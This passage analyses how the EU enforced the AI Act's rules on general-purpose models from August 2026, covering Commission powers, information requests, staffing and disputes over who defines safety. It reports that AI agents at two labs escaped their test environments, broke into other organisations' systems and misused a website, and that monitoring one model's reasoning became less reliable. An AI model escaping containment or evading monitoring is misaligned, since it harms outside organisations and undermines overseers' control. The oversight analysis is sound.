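CCIA Europe argued that signatories are at a disadvantage to companies that don't sign. That may be true of a company whose own methods are much cheaper than the Code's and still satisfy the AI Office. For a company that already does most of what the chapter requires, justifying its methods separately could easily take more work than signing.

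## Enforcement since August 2026

Until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish a company for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, whether or not the company had signed the Code. By early December, the Commission had demanded information from more than thirty companies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations into two developers, but it had announced no fines or orders.

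When Parliament and the member states passed the Digital Omnibus in July, they delayed the rules for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but they let enforcement against model providers begin on time. They also did not change the definition of systemic risk or the computing threshold. The Commission had proposed a further change, described in Revera's *EU AI Act Amendments*, under which the AI Office would supervise finished products as well as models when the same company makes both.

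### The four powers

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's powers article by article.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests since late August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through others, and demand access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Order a company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
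| 101 | Fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None announced |

The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the same ceiling for fines. A company with annual sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company. If it then makes a formal request, it must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and a deadline, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. A company that ignores the request can expect a second one, and then risks a fine. The Commission normally talks to the company again before ordering any changes. At that stage, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

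The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer. This may prove the more useful threat for enforcing the rules on catastrophic risk, because the AI Office mainly needs the test records to prove that a company misdescribed a test. It would struggle to prove that a risk tier is wrong, since each company sets its own tiers.

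### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who is well placed to know because his firm represents model providers. That date is consistent with Commissioner Virkkunen's statement, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some press reports give later dates, probably based on a 1 September briefing where the Commission confirmed the requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

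The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than thirty companies. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. It sent questions about safety only to some developers of the most advanced models. The headline of Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* does not distinguish between the two groups. By number of recipients, the first use of the powers was therefore mostly about copyright and transparency.

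Virkkunen described the safety questions to Euractiv and again in two October speeches, which Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes. They cover three subjects:

- how a company secures its models, including against theft by people or by an AI, and whether it runs them in environments they can't break out of;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with their recommendations;
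- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The chapter has detailed rules on all of these. The question about evaluators is the most revealing, because it concerns something that only the Code made a firm expectation. The AI Office has not yet shown how it will respond to a poor answer.

None of the three subjects is a particular catastrophic risk such as biological weapons. Protection against theft matters for all of them, though.

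The public descriptions of the requests do not mention discrimination either. Yet when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it included threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua. It has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires assessments of risks to rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, who considers that law the main framework for ChatGPT's risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. But the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build or train models, so it only partly closes the gap that CDT found in 2025. In November 2026 the members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera, one of the critics of the decision on discrimination,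 as one of their two chairs, which gives her a formal way to raise the subject.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers got no safety request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. Developers of some of the most capable models may therefore have avoided the first formal questions by cooperating informally. This fits the lighter supervision the Commission had promised signatories, but it lasted only until October.

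### The agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The incidents involved two of the listed risks, cyber-attack and loss of control. They tested the reporting rules within weeks of the start of enforcement.

OpenAI notified the EU of one attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, and the Commission confirmed in September that the company had filed a report on another episode, in which its agents had misused an outside website. It is unclear whether the reports were on time. Article 55 requires them "without undue delay", and the chapter sets deadlines of days for this. But the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report on the website episode arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about that episode for weeks before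 the company confirmed it publicly. In September, researchers also published an account of an attack that had taken place in May.

The chapter probably made it harder to keep such events from the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention break-ins to computer systems, but the chapter sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory has less room to argue that a break-in doesn't count. To encourage reporting, the chairs stated in a recital, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies may trust that assurance less if their own reports lead to fines.

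The Commission's response became firmer over the autumn. On 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and made formal requests. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had already named both companies as recipients of the requests.

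By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

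The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both labs were testing when the agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The duty to assess development risks would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But a court may hesitate to let a general duty override an explicit exemption. The Commission's case would be easier to make if one of the models involved was already on the market.

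Signatories may have promised more than the Act requires. In the chapter, they accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and agree to stop development if they find a risk unacceptable. A signatory would look inconsistent if it argued that its tests should be free from outside scrutiny, but the Commission can fine it only for breaking the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, compliance with the chapter during development, when these agents escaped, depends on the companies' goodwill.

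### How signatories apply the chapter

Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code. Outsiders can check such statements only in part, because companies file their documents with the AI Office through a confidential platform and the chapter requires them to publish little. The best public evidence is often the system card for a new model.

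Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, examined the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a capability test might mean that the model couldn't perform the task or only that it had been trained to refuse it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so its results are more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one.

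This fits the chapter's rule on drawing out dangerous abilities. But the chapter leaves open how to count refusals, and that choice can determine whether a model is released. Suppose the hypothetical provider's model, which solved 62% of the laboratory-planning problems, refused another 12%. The provider adds its usual safety margin of ten points. If it ignored the refusals, it would treat the score as 72%, and the model could go on sale with the right safeguards. If it counted them as successes, the score would be 84%, and its own Framework would bar the release.

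OpenAI also reported in the card that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend), and said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring. The Code's final text makes that decision easier to defend than the earlier drafts did, because its description of loss of control no longer mentions oversight. A company can argue that a model it can still shut down does not meet that description, even if nobody can follow the model's reasoning well. The Commission's November questions about monitoring suggest that the AI Office takes the problem seriously despite the narrower wording.

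Martino Lena's example from Anthropic is that the company did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Neither decision shows a breach of the chapter, which lets companies choose their evaluators and exempts some models. But Anthropic would have to explain its outside testing, or the lack of it, in the Model Report.

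These documents don't show how much the Code itself has changed companies' behaviour, because developers published system cards and worked with outside testers before it existed. The incident reports are better evidence of a change, since companies had no EU duty to report such events before August 2025. However, that duty comes from the Act rather than the Code.

### The official report on Commitment 8

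The AI Office can also make the chapter more precise without changing its text. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8, which is about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The report covers three measures: assigning responsibilities, providing resources and promoting a healthy attitude to risk. It concentrates on the first, which most needs clarification.

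Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four kinds of responsibility:

| Responsibility | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk |
| Risk ownership | Managing a particular risk |
| Support and monitoring | Helping those who manage risks and checking their work |
| Risk assurance | Giving the company's leadership an independent view of whether the process works |

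The report interprets these terms as a court might, starting with their ordinary meaning and then considering the surrounding text, related law and the purpose of the rule. It also takes account of two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect). It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to suggest priorities for companies, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

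A checklist helps officials ask specific questions, such as how a company keeps the two jobs apart when the same person runs a research team and monitors its risks. The legal weight of the report is less clear. Signatories accept that they must interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act, but a company could argue that a report with recommendations is not formal guidance.

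The report also covers one of the less controversial subjects. A similar report on how large a safety margin must be, or on when a biological risk becomes unacceptable, would affect release decisions much more directly, but it would be much harder to write because aviation and other older industries have no comparable figures to borrow.

### Staff and the chairs' other requests

When the Code came out in July 2025, the safety chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but warned in the same statement that it would fail without a stronger regulator. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 on the whole team implementing the Act. They also urged the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which approaches leading researchers directly, pays well above normal government salaries and hires quickly.

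Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the powers took effect. In late September the New York Times counted about 40 in the safety unit, according to Uuk. If both figures describe the unit the chairs had in mind, it had well under half the staff they considered necessary.

The comparison is worrying because enforcing the chapter requires skilled officials. To judge whether a company's tiers, margins and tests are "appropriate", an official must understand the model about as well as the company's own staff do. The unit must make these judgments for each leading developer while also investigating incidents.

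The Commission has acted on some of the chairs' other requests:

| Request in July 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Review and update the chapter about every two years | Review promised; no revised Code |
| Keep the duties to the most advanced models, for example by raising the computing threshold | Threshold unchanged |
| Open a channel for whistleblowers | Open since late 2025 |
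| Set up a unit to follow developments in AI | Regular briefings, but no new unit announced |
| Work more closely with other governments | Talks through the G7, G20 and UN |

The first review is not yet overdue, because the Code is less than 18 months old. The unchanged threshold is a bigger problem for a small office, because each additional company above it gives the office more documents to read. The chairs had also suggested that the Commission could give companies a quick and reliable way to contest their classification, which would not require changing the threshold.

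Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the Commission launched the whistleblower tool around the end of November 2025. Employees can use it to tell the AI Office about suspected breaches. The chairs had asked for anonymous communication and the same rights that national reporting channels offer, such as deadlines for a response. They had also asked the Commission to publicise the channel.

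The AI Office has also added expertise by appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and putting out a tender for technical help on AI safety. One part of the tender is devoted to evaluating agents, according to the European Commission. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Contractors and other agencies can run tests, but the AI Office still has to decide whether a company has broken the law. The scientific panel that can alert the AI Office to dangerous models did not meet in person until 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

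### Who defines what is safe enough

Martino Lena argues that more access to companies would not solve the main problem. In her view, the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare. Companies decide what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they present these decisions as technical though they are partly value judgements. One of her examples is OpenAI's treatment of refusals. She thinks it is defensible, but the company did not have to identify it as a choice.

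In an open letter to the European Council, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. The three groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance on computing power and test results, and to use all its powers if necessary, up to removing a model from the market. Axel Voss, who had also protested in 2025 against the treatment of discrimination, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

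The Commission has responded mainly to the complaint that it does too little. Regnier insisted in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper, and Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing it despite American opposition to international rules. The Commission's best defence on the question of who defines safety is the law itself. The AI Office can reject a company's criteria as inappropriate or behind the state of the art, and under Article 92 it can test the model without relying on the company's results. This is a good answer in principle, but it will persuade critics only once the AI Office has publicly rejected a company's definition, and it has not yet announced such a decision.

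The AI Office has begun work on definitions for outside testing. It held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Clearer requirements would make it harder for a company to reject every applicant and then claim it could find no one suitable. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models. The Hungarian government has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs.

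Martino Lena's own, more modest proposal is that the next revision of the Code include a public list, written by the AI Office, of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. A company would explain its choice at each point but remain free to choose. Officials could then see, for example, that four developers count refusals as successes and a fifth does not, and ask the fifth why. Signatories would probably agree to this more readily than to a common limit on risk.
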